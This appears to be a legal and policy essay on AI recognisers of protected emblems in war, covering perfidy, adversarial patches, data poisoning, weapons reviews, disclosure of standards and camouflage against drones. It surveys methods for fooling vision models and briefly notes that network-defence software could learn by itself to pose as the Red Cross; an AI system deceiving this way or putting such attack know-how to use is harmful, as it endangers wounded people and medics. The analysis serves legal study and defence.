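Price has the better argument on the wording, but White, Kwik and Velenczei have the better one on the purpose. The password comparison only partly fits a recogniser. An army can change a password every day, but a red cross has to stay the same and be known to everyone, as Price acknowledges about emblems in general. However, a machine-only pattern exploits a weakness in one army's model, which that army may be able to fix.

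Requiring that a human be deceived also leads to odd results. Price discusses this objection with two versions of the pacemaker. If the wearer has to approve the false update on a phone, the malware deceives a person and is perfidious, but if the pacemaker accepts the update automatically, the malware is not perfidious. Similarly, a pattern that makes a recogniser report a red cross would deceive a person if an operator saw the alert and called off the strike, but not if the software sat inside a missile and vetoed the strike itself. The tank's crew might not know whether they were committing perfidy or a lawful ruse, because the answer would depend on the design of the enemy's weapon.

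Price considers a sticker, much like the pattern on the tank, that a soldier wears on clothing and that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross but people do not notice. Price accepts that if such stickers were lawful, armies might stop using weapons that can tell soldiers from civilians, or might program them to be less careful. Price proposes leaving the rule on perfidy unchanged and extending the rule on emblems to images meant to look like emblems to a machine.

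That change would cover more cases than the wider reading of perfidy. White, Kwik and Velenczei count a deception as perfidy only if it leads to human harm. A tank crew that used the pattern just to survive, and never exploited the veto to attack anyone, would not meet their definition but would break Price's extended emblem rule, because misusing an emblem is unlawful even when it harms nobody. Fighters who seek a false veto often want only to save a vehicle, so the emblem rule matters more for recognisers than the argument about confidence.

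An extended rule would still have to define what it covers. White, Kwik and Velenczei give the example of a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but that the enemy's software classifies as "medical convoy". A rule limited to images would miss this, while one covering anything that triggers a protected label could include ordinary camouflage that happens to trigger one, unless the rule also required knowledge or intent.

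Intent may be hard to prove. A state could say that its AI learned the deception by itself and that nobody planned it. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* explains how this could happen with software that defends computer networks. If presenting its network as the Red Cross's reduces attacks, the software may learn to do it without anyone programming the tactic. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their argument to deliberate deception and leave open what should happen when nobody clearly intended to deceive.

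### Hiding a hospital's emblem

Someone who covers a hospital's emblem, or uses an adversarial patch so that software fails to recognise it, is hiding protection that exists. The rules on perfidy and emblems mainly deal with false claims to protection, so they fit this case badly. The hospital stays protected even without a visible mark.

If the army attacking the hospital obscured the emblem, the case is simple because the army knew that the building was a hospital and attacked it on purpose.

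If the other side covered the sign, hoping that its enemy would bomb the hospital and take the blame, the strict duties of an attacker, including the duty not to target civilians, apply if the deception counts as an attack. Covering a sign is not violent in itself, but Kwik argues that a countermeasure is an attack if the party using it intends or can foresee violent results. When a party deliberately makes an enemy weapon fire on civilians, Kwik treats that party as the attacker, even though it never controlled the weapon.

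Kwik does not discuss covering an emblem, which differs from those examples because it removes a safeguard without choosing the target. But if the party knew that a strike on the hospital was coming and covered the emblem so that the weapon's recogniser would not stop the strike, the party would probably be responsible as an attacker under Kwik's test. If it knew of no planned strike, the harm might be too uncertain for the test to make it responsible.

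The same reasoning makes poisoned training data harder to classify. Kwik doubts that tampering with a system counts as an attack if the enemy will not use the system until a month later, in a place and manner the tamperer cannot predict. A hidden trigger is more likely to count as an attack, because the person who planted it can choose when to set it off.

Experts disagree about when a party that interferes with an enemy weapon takes on an attacker's legal duties. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 study of the law of war, assigns those duties to the interfering party if it intends the weapon to strike protected people or places. If it only foresees that the weapon will start hitting targets indiscriminately, the weapon's owner keeps them. Kwik would transfer them to the interfering party in both cases, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the interference in time. Hiding an emblem could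 break the law even if it did not count as an attack, because a party that is not an attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians.

### What a deceived attacker still owes

An army still has its legal duties when the enemy breaks the rules. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, a duty that a recogniser in effect automates.

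Under Article 51(8), violations by one side do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including these precautions. Strictly, this refers to violations of Article 51 itself, such as using civilians as shields, but Kwik applies the same principle to countermeasures against AI. Kwik argues that even if the deceiving side counts as an attacker, the weapon's owner must keep checking that its systems are reliable.

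Suppose an enemy has painted red crosses on 100 ammunition trucks. Once the attacking army has verified that a particular truck is military, it may attack that truck despite the cross. It may not set its weapons to ignore every red cross in the area, because some may be genuine. It may switch off a recogniser that has become useless, since no treaty requires one, but it must then do whatever else is feasible to identify real medical vehicles.

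Kwik holds the owner responsible only for deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify. A commander whose recogniser missed a hospital because of an unknown patch might have broken no rule. That excuse would be much weaker after a second strike caused by the same patch. Kwik wants owners to keep proper records and examine their systems after use, because they may be the only ones who can find out what went wrong. Devitt and colleagues similarly want their proposed network of people and AI to record information automatically for legal review.

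### Do weapons reviews require adversarial testing?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It prescribes no method and does not mention testing. White, Kwik and Velenczei say it is still an open question how these reviews should deal with attempts to manipulate a weapon's recognition software.

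There is a good argument that some adversarial testing is necessary for an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets. The weapon must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians in the conditions its owner expects, and in war those include an enemy trying to deceive it. A reviewer who has seen only results from unaltered images cannot judge whether the weapon can do this.

The argument is weaker for a missile built to Galliott and Scholz's design, in which people choose the target and the recogniser can only stop the attack. Without the recogniser, it would be an ordinary guided missile, which is generally lawful. Adding a recogniser that a patch can defeat does not make it unlawful, so the missile could pass a legal review even if the recogniser hardly worked. But if commanders rely on the recogniser and check targets less carefully themselves, reviewers would have to consider how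 well it works under attack. False vetoes are even less likely to affect the review's result, because sparing a lawful target breaks no rule.

Some countermeasures may need their own legal review, because Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling military AI, argues that a tool should be judged by how a state intends to use it and what effects the state can foresee, whatever the tool's physical form. On that view, a state that planned to issue a pattern that machines would classify as a red cross should first have lawyers decide whether using it would be a lawful ruse.

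### The US directive on autonomous weapons

American policy goes further than Article 36. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing to give confidence that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must design AI-enabled weapons to be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which would help if an enemy found a new way to deceive it.

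Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. An approved weapon may need a new review if the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

These rules leave several gaps in their coverage of recognisers. A missile that attacks only targets a person has chosen counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs testing and a legal review but no senior approval. Software that only alerts an officer may fall outside the directive if it is not part of a weapon system. The directive sets no pass mark for resisting adversarial attacks, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability.

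The directive's definition of failure is also a problem. The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which means using force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A recogniser is supposed to catch cases like Minab, where planners apparently intended to hit the building but were wrong about what it was. If the recogniser missed the school and the missile hit its assigned coordinates, it is unclear whether the strike would count as an unintended engagement. False vetoes fit the definition of failure slightly better, because it covers any loss of intended function, including through decoys and spoofing, and the directive says that a weapon must still meet its mission objectives.

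The 2023 text may change, because a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The article recommends clearer definitions, particularly of the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. In its example, a drone swarm is sent to strike a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones are then allowed to search for the tanks one by one, they are more likely to encounter an ambulance that no planner has checked, yet the swarm might still avoid senior review.

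### Would a new rule help?

Galliott and Scholz's view is that disabling a recogniser to cause a disaster is a crime. Kwik's reasoning supports this mainly where the person knows a strike is coming and wants it to hit a hospital. It gives less support where the person acts long before any strike, or only wants to protect a tank.

States could go further and ban all countermeasures to recognisers, but such a rule would forbid too much. Smoke, jamming and camouflage interfere with recognisers and also have ordinary lawful uses. The Kharkiv ambulances that jam drones could break a rule meant to protect them. An army could also claim legal protection for a weapon's whole targeting system by putting a recogniser inside it.

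A narrower rule could prohibit two acts. The first is designing a signal or pattern to make a machine wrongly identify something as protected, which extends Price's proposal beyond images. The second is hiding a protected object's status to bring about an attack on it. Both prohibitions depend on purpose, so using smoke to cover a retreat would remain lawful. Investigators would have to prove that purpose, although a pattern that reliably produced the label "red cross" would be evidence that it was designed to do so.

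The obvious place to negotiate such a rule is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news site, the states instead told their expert group to work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed one.

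Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

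Løvold describes the planned instrument as having no clear content, so the mandate gives little assurance that the instrument will address deception or require weapons to withstand it. Even a strong instrument on autonomous weapons might not cover a recogniser in a missile whose target a person has chosen. States that want to outlaw red crosses that only machines would recognise could instead try to amend the rules on emblems, which apply to every kind of weapon.

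## How much of the recognition standard should be public?

A recognition standard would specify for weapons makers what protected objects look like and how reliably a recogniser must find them. It would have at least seven parts, and its owners could publish some and keep others secret.

| Part | Who needs it | What an adversary gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking specification | Hospitals, medics, aid groups and manufacturers | Instructions for a convincing copy |
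| Test procedure | Manufacturers, legal reviewers and outside critics | A way to spot conditions that nobody tests |
| Pass mark | The same people, and commanders | A rough idea of how often the recogniser fails |
| Training data | Developers | Material for a similar model, and pictures of medical units |
| Model weights | Developers and some testers | A white-box attack |
| Held-out test images | Only the people who run the test | A manufacturer could train on them to inflate its score |
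| Private signing keys | Only the hospital or authority that owns each key | The power to forge a signed emblem |

The marking specification has to be public, because clinics need to know how large to paint the emblem and where to put it so that weapons can recognize it. The specification would show a forger the smallest copy that works, but anyone can already copy a red cross. Private signing keys have to stay secret, because anyone who has one can forge signatures.

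Held-out test images, which developers never see during training, have to stay secret from the manufacturer as well as the enemy. A developer who trained on them could score nearly 100% with a recogniser that finds far fewer emblems in war. Replacing a leaked set would be slow, because a good test needs many pictures. If a recogniser finds the emblem in 90 of 100 pictures, its true rate could be from about 83% to 94%. If it finds 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

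If the published test procedure shows that testers never tried fog, an enemy learns where to look for a weakness, but critics could also get fog added to the test. Commanders also need the pass mark to know how far they can rely on a recogniser. Publishing the procedure and the pass mark therefore seems worth the risk. It is harder to decide whether to publish the training data and the weights.

### The case for openness

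Galliott and Scholz want anyone to have access to the code and data of a MinAI recogniser, including pictures of red crosses in real scenes. They expect outsiders to keep testing it under realistic conditions, so that developers can keep hardening it. Poorer states could adopt it at low cost, and defence companies that ignored a free safeguard would come under moral pressure. They also want states to share technical data and algorithms through their Article 36 weapons reviews.

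Just Security proposes an ICRC working group, possibly with OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, that would cover only training data and standards. Aid groups use many different logos, and a developer working in secret could easily leave out a small charity's. If the collection were public, the charity could check whether its logo was included.

Just Security acknowledges that bad actors might misuse emblems or poison the training data, but argues that an army must still protect civilians. That duty doesn't determine how much of the standard to publish, because an army could also meet it with a secret recogniser.

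Openness would also make it harder for an army to field a recogniser that fails unnoticed. If outsiders can't examine the model, they can't tell a weak recogniser from a deliberately useless one.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing the weights would allow white-box attacks, and an attacker could try thousands of patterns in private before using one. A free model also gives all its users the same weaknesses. If 30 armies installed it, a pattern that worked against one army's drones would probably work against the other armies' drones.

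The most serious objection to publishing a recognition model is that an army that attacks medical units on purpose could run it on its own drone footage and treat each detection as a target. Detailed pictures of field hospitals would also help that army find them. A large army could collect and label such pictures itself, so publication would matter most for a smaller force that has drones but few engineers.

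### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of openness often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes this advice in Fabien Petitcolas's English translation. Modern ciphers follow it: the method is public, and only the key is secret. If a key leaks, a computer can choose a new one in a fraction of a second, and the old key can't decrypt later messages.

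*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning, advising defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret if they can efficiently generate a new one after a leak.

A hospital can easily replace a leaked signing key, though weapons still have to learn that the old key is no longer valid. Replacing a recogniser's weights is harder. Engineers would have to retrain the model, test it again and load it into every weapon, and the new model might well have the old weakness. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of clothing patterns that hide pedestrians, found that a pattern designed on the YOLOv5 detector succeeded in 87.05% of cases against the older YOLOv2. Two versions of one recogniser, trained on the same emblem pictures, would resemble each other more than those two detectors do. However, YOLOv2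 is easy to fool, so a modern recogniser might do better.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not require developers to publish everything. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes secrecy as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from secrecy as one measure among several. A developer could follow the principle by hardening a recogniser against white-box attacks and still keep its weights private. The hardening matters because an enemy who recovers a weapon that crashed or failed to explode may be able to extract the model.

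### How much protection does secrecy give?

An attacker without the weights has to build the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, described substitute models as an easy way around some defences that hide information. The value of keeping the weights secret therefore depends on how much weaker the attack becomes when it is transferred.

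*AdvSerial* compares seven earlier clothing patterns, all designed on YOLOv2. They succeeded in 40% to 69% of cases against YOLOv2 and in 20% to 30% against Faster R-CNN. Plain and random patterns also caused misses, about 14% on YOLOv2 and 6% on Faster R-CNN. After subtracting these, the average success rate falls by roughly half, from about 40 points on YOLOv2 to about 19 on Faster R-CNN.

Secrecy doesn't explain all of that loss. Faster R-CNN also made fewer mistakes with ordinary patterns, so it may simply be a better detector. A fairer test would compare two attacks on Faster R-CNN, one designed with its weights and one without. The paper's new pattern did much better than the other seven, but its reported success rates conflict. One comparison gives about 79% against Faster R-CNN, while another gives at most 29.9% for patterns designed on any YOLO model.

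In aerial images, black-box attacks can be almost as effective as white-box ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patches lowered average precision by up to 87.86% in white-box attacks and up to 85.48% in black-box ones. These are the attacker's best results, so they show that secrecy can fail, but not that it usually does. By contrast, Kumar and Agarwal tested patches that were not designed for detectors, and these lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision only from 36.88 to 33.62.

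Another comparison is possible because Shrestha and colleagues used the weights of only one detector and one segmentation model to design the simulated vehicle patches they compared. The table gives the patches' success rates after subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal.

| Test | Model used in the design | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| *AdvSerial*, seven earlier patterns | 40–69% success | 20–30% success |
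| *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, best results | 87.86% fall in average precision | 85.48% fall |
| Shrestha and colleagues, detectors | 1.7–1.9 points | 0.4–2.6 points |
| Shrestha and colleagues, segmentation models | 10.0–12.7 points | 1.3–59.6 points |

Having the detector's weights gave the attacker no clear benefit here, probably because the patches barely worked on any detector. The worst-affected segmentation model was one whose weights the researchers had not used. A weak model can be easier to fool without access to its weights than a stronger model whose weights the attacker has.

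All these tests tried to hide people or vehicles, so they say little about how far secrecy would prevent false vetoes.

### Who finds the flaw first?

Park and Park use game theory to defend openness. In their model, honest testers and attackers choose which systems to examine. Honest testers get the flaws they find fixed, while attackers exploit them and usually expect a larger reward. Only closed systems take effort to examine. Park and Park prove that if enough people are looking, an attacker is more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one.

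Suppose nine honest testers and one attacker, all equally skilled, examine an open recogniser. The attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw first. If the developers close the system, eight of the honest testers may decide it isn't worth the effort. The attacker, who has more to gain, stays and would then have a 50% chance of being first.

The argument works well for web browsers but less well for weapons. Park and Park assume that honest testers and attackers have the same range of skills, whereas an enemy state could put a well-funded laboratory on the problem. Their proof also needs some honest testers who can examine the open system for free. Downloading weights may cost nothing, but outdoor trials with drones and printed patches cost money. Finding a flaw first also helps only if someone fixes it.

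In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether attackers would have discovered the information anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. Publishing a software bug usually helps defenders, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically.

Mechanical locks are a contrasting example. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, so many buildings stayed vulnerable after publication. A recogniser falls between the two cases because it is software but may sit inside a sealed missile in a depot. If a force owns 2,000 such missiles and can update 50 a week, updating them all takes 40 weeks. If a researcher publishes a flaw one month after reporting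 it, about 1,800 missiles will still have it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the information but not to find it themselves. For published weights, this might be an armed group that can run existing attack software but couldn't build a good substitute model. Publishing a finished pattern would help groups with even less skill, because they would only have to print it.

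Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will do more harm than good in a significant share of cases. One of their examples involves a detection system, which is similar to a recogniser. When the makers of Grover, a program that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their own detection system, the articles that got past it were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make such detection systems freely available.

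### The hospital list in Syria

Sharing protective information with armed forces has had bad results before. In 2014 OCHA set up a "deconfliction" system in Syria to tell military forces where hospitals and aid sites were, so that they could avoid them. According to the UN summary reproduced in Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, aid groups volunteered their coordinates and OCHA passed them to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. OCHA did not send them to the Syrian government, but expected Russia to do so.

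In April 2019 Syrian forces, with Russian support, began an offensive in the north-west, and bombs hit hospitals on the list. An official at a medical charity told The Century Foundation, a US think tank, of ten attacks on nine listed clinics. Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, asked the Security Council why a hospital would share its location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". Russia and Syria denied attacking civilian sites.

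*New York Times* reporters then gathered evidence that Russian pilots had bombed four listed hospitals on 5 and 6 May. Flight observers' logs placed the pilots above the hospitals when the bombs hit, and the pilots confirmed each bombing in radio recordings (The Moscow Times, 2019). In one case, a ground controller gave the pilot the hospital's exact coordinates, according to Deccan Herald. The *New York Times* also compiled a list of 182 protected sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April 2019 (*The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat).

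A UN Board of Inquiry examined six incidents and found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out four of them. Those four attacks hit a health centre, a hospital and a child protection centre (UN News, 2020), and a school (BBC News, *Syria War*). The board found it "plausible" that the government or its allies had carried out a fifth, and thought that opposition or jihadist fighters had probably carried out the sixth, on a refugee camp. It also established that OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for three of the sites, so a wrong address on the list does not explain the attacks on those three.

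The Board left the main question open. It could not visit the sites, made no legal findings and lacked the evidence for firm conclusions about who was responsible. It could not tell whether Syria had ever received the list. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, a campaign group, objects in *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* that the Board never addressed whether anyone had used the list to choose targets.

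The evidence that pilots deliberately bombed listed hospitals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the list led them there. They could have obtained exact coordinates from a drone or an informer. A Syrian monitoring group cited by The Century Foundation counted 24 clinics attacked in four weeks, and only six of them had given their coordinates to OCHA. The attackers evidently found the other 18 without the list. We would also need to know how many listed and unlisted clinics there were in total to tell whether listing made an attack more likely.

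Suspicion alone led some medical charities to refuse to join the system, according to Chatham House's *Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict* (2024). *The cascading impacts of attacks on health in Syria* quotes a doctor who had shared coordinates as saying "we were regarded as enemies and then were attacked". Hospitals moved into basements and caves and stopped displaying the emblem, according to UN investigators quoted by The Century Foundation, so a recogniser would have had little to detect.

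The Board recommended sharing the list more widely, including directly with Syria unless an aid group objected, and asking every recipient to confirm receipt. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre thought the UN should have stopped sharing it with parties it suspected. Each position makes sense for a different kind of recipient. Chatham House treats good faith as a precondition for any such system, and a careful army can't avoid a clinic it doesn't know about. With a hostile army, the main benefit of sharing the list is proof that the army knew where the clinic was. Russia left the arrangement in 2020.

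Articles of War's *Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals* suggests barring offenders from the list or making the locations less exact. But if the list placed a hospital only to within a kilometre, the weapon would need a no-strike radius of at least a kilometre. That radius would cover about 3.1 square kilometres, 100 times the area covered by a 100-metre radius, and would shield far more military targets.

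Scrambling the coordinates, so that a weapon could check for a match without storing a readable list, would not hide them for long. Syria covers about 185,000 square kilometres, or 18.5 million 100-metre squares. Someone who had extracted the scrambled list and the checking software could test every square in minutes.

### Publishing some parts and not others

A marking specification carries less risk than the Syrian list, because it describes how any hospital should mark itself and gives no locations. A standards body could publish it with the test procedure, the pass mark and each recogniser's overall scores, including those under attack. An enemy would learn from these scores that an attack sometimes works, but not which pattern to use.

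The training data could be divided into public and restricted parts. Publishing pictures of emblems on walls, tents and vehicles would reveal little, since an enemy can paint a red cross and photograph it. Pictures of real field hospitals are more sensitive, but developers could replace many of them with pictures from exercises. Anyone could be allowed to view the public collection without being able to add to it. A small group could check each new picture for poisoning, while charities and researchers looked for gaps.

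The weights have the strongest case for secrecy, particularly because someone could use a published recogniser to find hospitals. But the standard should require the recogniser to pass a white-box test, in case the weights leak. Selected testers would need full access to the recogniser, preferably on the developer's premises and with the right to publish their overall findings. If the army chose all the testers, outsiders would have little reason to believe the results.

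Other researchers could submit pictures to an online test service, but if it returned an exact score for every picture, an attacker could use those scores for a black-box attack like the one in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. The service could instead return one overall result for each large batch and limit the number of batches. At 100 queries a month, an attack that needed 110,000 queries would take about 92 years, though newer methods may need fewer and an attacker could open many accounts.

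Armies could also put different models in different weapons. On average, the seven clothing patterns succeeded 54% of the time against the model they were designed on and 26% against another. If half the weapons carried each model, a pattern with those success rates would succeed 40% of the time overall. An attacker could reduce the benefit of mixing models by designing a pattern on both at once.

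Variety also helps only if every model is good. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), camouflage patterns tested on several detectors lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37, but by only 0.18 on YOLOv9e, the most resistant. Replacing half of a fleet's YOLOv9e models with weaker ones for variety could make the fleet easier to fool. Each extra model also needs its own tests, which poorer states may not be able to afford.

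Under staged disclosure, a tester who finds a flaw would tell the developer and the armies that use the model first, and the public later. The delay should depend on how long it takes to update the weapons, so the one-month delay common for software would often be too short. There should also be a final deadline, or an army could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

Hospitals may need guidance on a weakness before the public learns about it. If a recogniser misses emblems on rusty roofs, for example, the ICRC could tell every hospital to repaint its roof without explaining why.

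## What happens as each side adapts to the other?

Once a recognition standard is in use, an adversary can copy the protected signs or hide them. When the army using the recogniser notices the trick, its developers retrain the model, and the adversary tries something else. The adversary usually adapts faster, because repainting a truck takes about a day, while updating a stock of missiles can take most of a year.

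### Zebra stripes and bomber tyres

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold, contrasting stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two patterns, one like a zebra's and one of leaf-like swirls. The bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made drone that can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm. Ukraine was using it against supply routes far behind the front.

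Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), a US-funded broadcaster, that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", making it less like the pictures used to train the model. He expected any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life", according to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a summary from his own research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory. Developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, RFE/RL's original report of 4 June, attributes the same view to the experts interviewed for it.

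There is little evidence that the paint works. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that it "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk has good reason to say that and gave no figures, but one of the Russian bloggers also doubted the paint, in a post quoted by Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The same article cites the researcher Branka Marijan, who points out that stripes offer little protection against a thermal camera. Newdick notes that they also make a truck more conspicuous to people. The stripes could therefore help mainly while a drone is searching by itself.

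There is equally little evidence of retraining. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers were adapting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Brave1 did not say how long an update took or whether it restored detection. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Someone still has to find and label the striped trucks in that footage.

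An earlier Russian trick gives a better idea of the timing. In 2023, satellite pictures showed bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats Moore's statement as confirmation of the tyres' purpose, but does not show that they ever saved a bomber from a missile.

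Moore's main complaint was that retraining is too slow. If developers take six months to train a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, and the model fails again.

Retraining can also create new dangers for civilians. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A weapon that had learned to treat stripes as hostile might therefore target a striped delivery van, and a recogniser that looked only for red crosses would not stop the attack.

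### How long each step takes

Both Russian tricks were meant to hide lawful targets from software that looks for them. A trick against a protected-object recogniser would set off a similar cycle, but the response would take longer. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the 40 weeks, which comes from the earlier example of a force that can update 50 of its 2,000 missiles a week.

| Step | Likely time | Main cost |
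|---|---|---|
| Paint a false emblem or cover a real one | Hours | Paint or cloth |
| Notice the trick | Days or weeks for false emblems, possibly never for hidden ones | Surveillance and analysts |
| Collect pictures, label them and retrain | Days to months | Thousands of labelled pictures |
| Retest the model | Weeks to months | Field trials and legal review |
| Update the weapons | Days for new drones, 40 weeks for the missiles | Depot staff and weapons out of service |
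| Change the protective sign itself | Years | Agreement between states, and new markings for every hospital |

A false emblem is easier to notice than a hidden one. If a military truck carries a false emblem, the weapon spares it and logs a veto, so planners can look at the truck again and may see soldiers unloading shells from it. When someone hides a hospital's emblem, the recogniser records nothing unusual, and the strike may destroy the evidence.

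A simple ratio shows how much the delay matters:

**share of time a trick works = response time ÷ time between new tricks**

If the army takes four weeks to respond to each new trick and the enemy finds one every twelve weeks, the enemy has a working trick a third of the time. It always has one if the army takes six months and the enemy changes tricks every month. Both estimates assume that every new trick succeeds, but some will fail, and a retrained model may still recognise the old ones.

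Cheap drones have an advantage here because an army that uses up its stock every few weeks can load the latest model into each new batch. The missiles in the example would get a new model an average of about 20 weeks after it was ready.

Moore wanted to shorten the response by letting users label new pictures and send them for retraining. That makes sense for a model that finds aircraft, but for a recogniser it would give an enemy another way to insert poisoned data. The army would also still have to retest the retrained model, because one that had just learned to reject a false emblem might also have started to reject some real ones.

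Developers could instead prepare for tricks that nobody has used yet. Newdick notes that models can be trained quickly in a digital environment, so developers could train them on thousands of computer-generated paint schemes. But Newdick also says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of new patterns. The patch defence that failed against an unfamiliar T-shirt is a reason for caution.

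### Why protective signs are different

An army can retrain its recognition system to treat the pattern on a striped truck as hostile, because nothing harmless looks like it. Retraining cannot teach the system to distinguish a well-painted false red cross from a real one, because the two look the same.

The sign is also hard to change, because the red cross has to mean the same thing to every army, whereas Russian crews can change their patterns from stripes to swirls overnight. Its simple design makes it easier to forge, but the ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) explains that the design is simple partly because the emblem is used in war, where speed matters.

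The biggest difference is who is harmed. The Russian army loses trucks if zebra paint stops working, but if soldiers stop trusting the red cross, the wounded and the people treating them lose protection, even though most of them had no part in the deception.

Rolle and Lafontaine (2010), in *The emblem that cried wolf*, compare this to the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. They warn that careless use dilutes the emblem's "protective value", and they want a clear distinction between those entitled to display it and everyone else, including other aid groups and commercial partners. Their article introduces the ICRC's *Study on the Use of the Emblems* (2011), which covers 51 questions about the rules, including eight on preventing and stopping misuse.

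Commercial misuse of the red cross can also cause a false veto, without any enemy involvement. The emblem on a pharmacy or a delivery van deceives few soldiers, but a detector may pick it up.

The study sets out rules and recommendations but does not measure how far misuse reduces respect for the emblem. Individual cases of misuse are easier to find. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posed as aid workers to rescue 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas. A video later showed a team member wearing a red cross before the operation began, and the ICRC called this an apparently "deliberate misuse", according to Swissinfo's *ICRC "deplores" improper use of emblem*. The video is good evidence of misuse, but it cannot show whether guerrillas trusted real Red Cross staff less afterwards.

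### Medics who remove the emblem

Many medics in Ukraine no longer want the emblem on their uniforms or vehicles. By November 2022, Ukrainian military doctors, nurses and paramedics were taking red crosses off their uniforms to avoid deliberate attack, according to a training charity quoted in The Sunday Post's *Russian forces deliberately target Ukraine medical staff*. A doctor who runs a front-line hospital later told CEPA that a marked ambulance would "be hit within 15 minutes". Medics are now told to remove their markings.

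A senior Ukrainian paramedic told RFE/RL that medical vehicles had become a priority target for Russian drone operators. Italian forces bombed Red Cross hospitals in Ethiopia in the 1930s (The Kyiv Independent, 2026), so the paramedic exaggerated in saying that "no one touched the red cross" in past wars.

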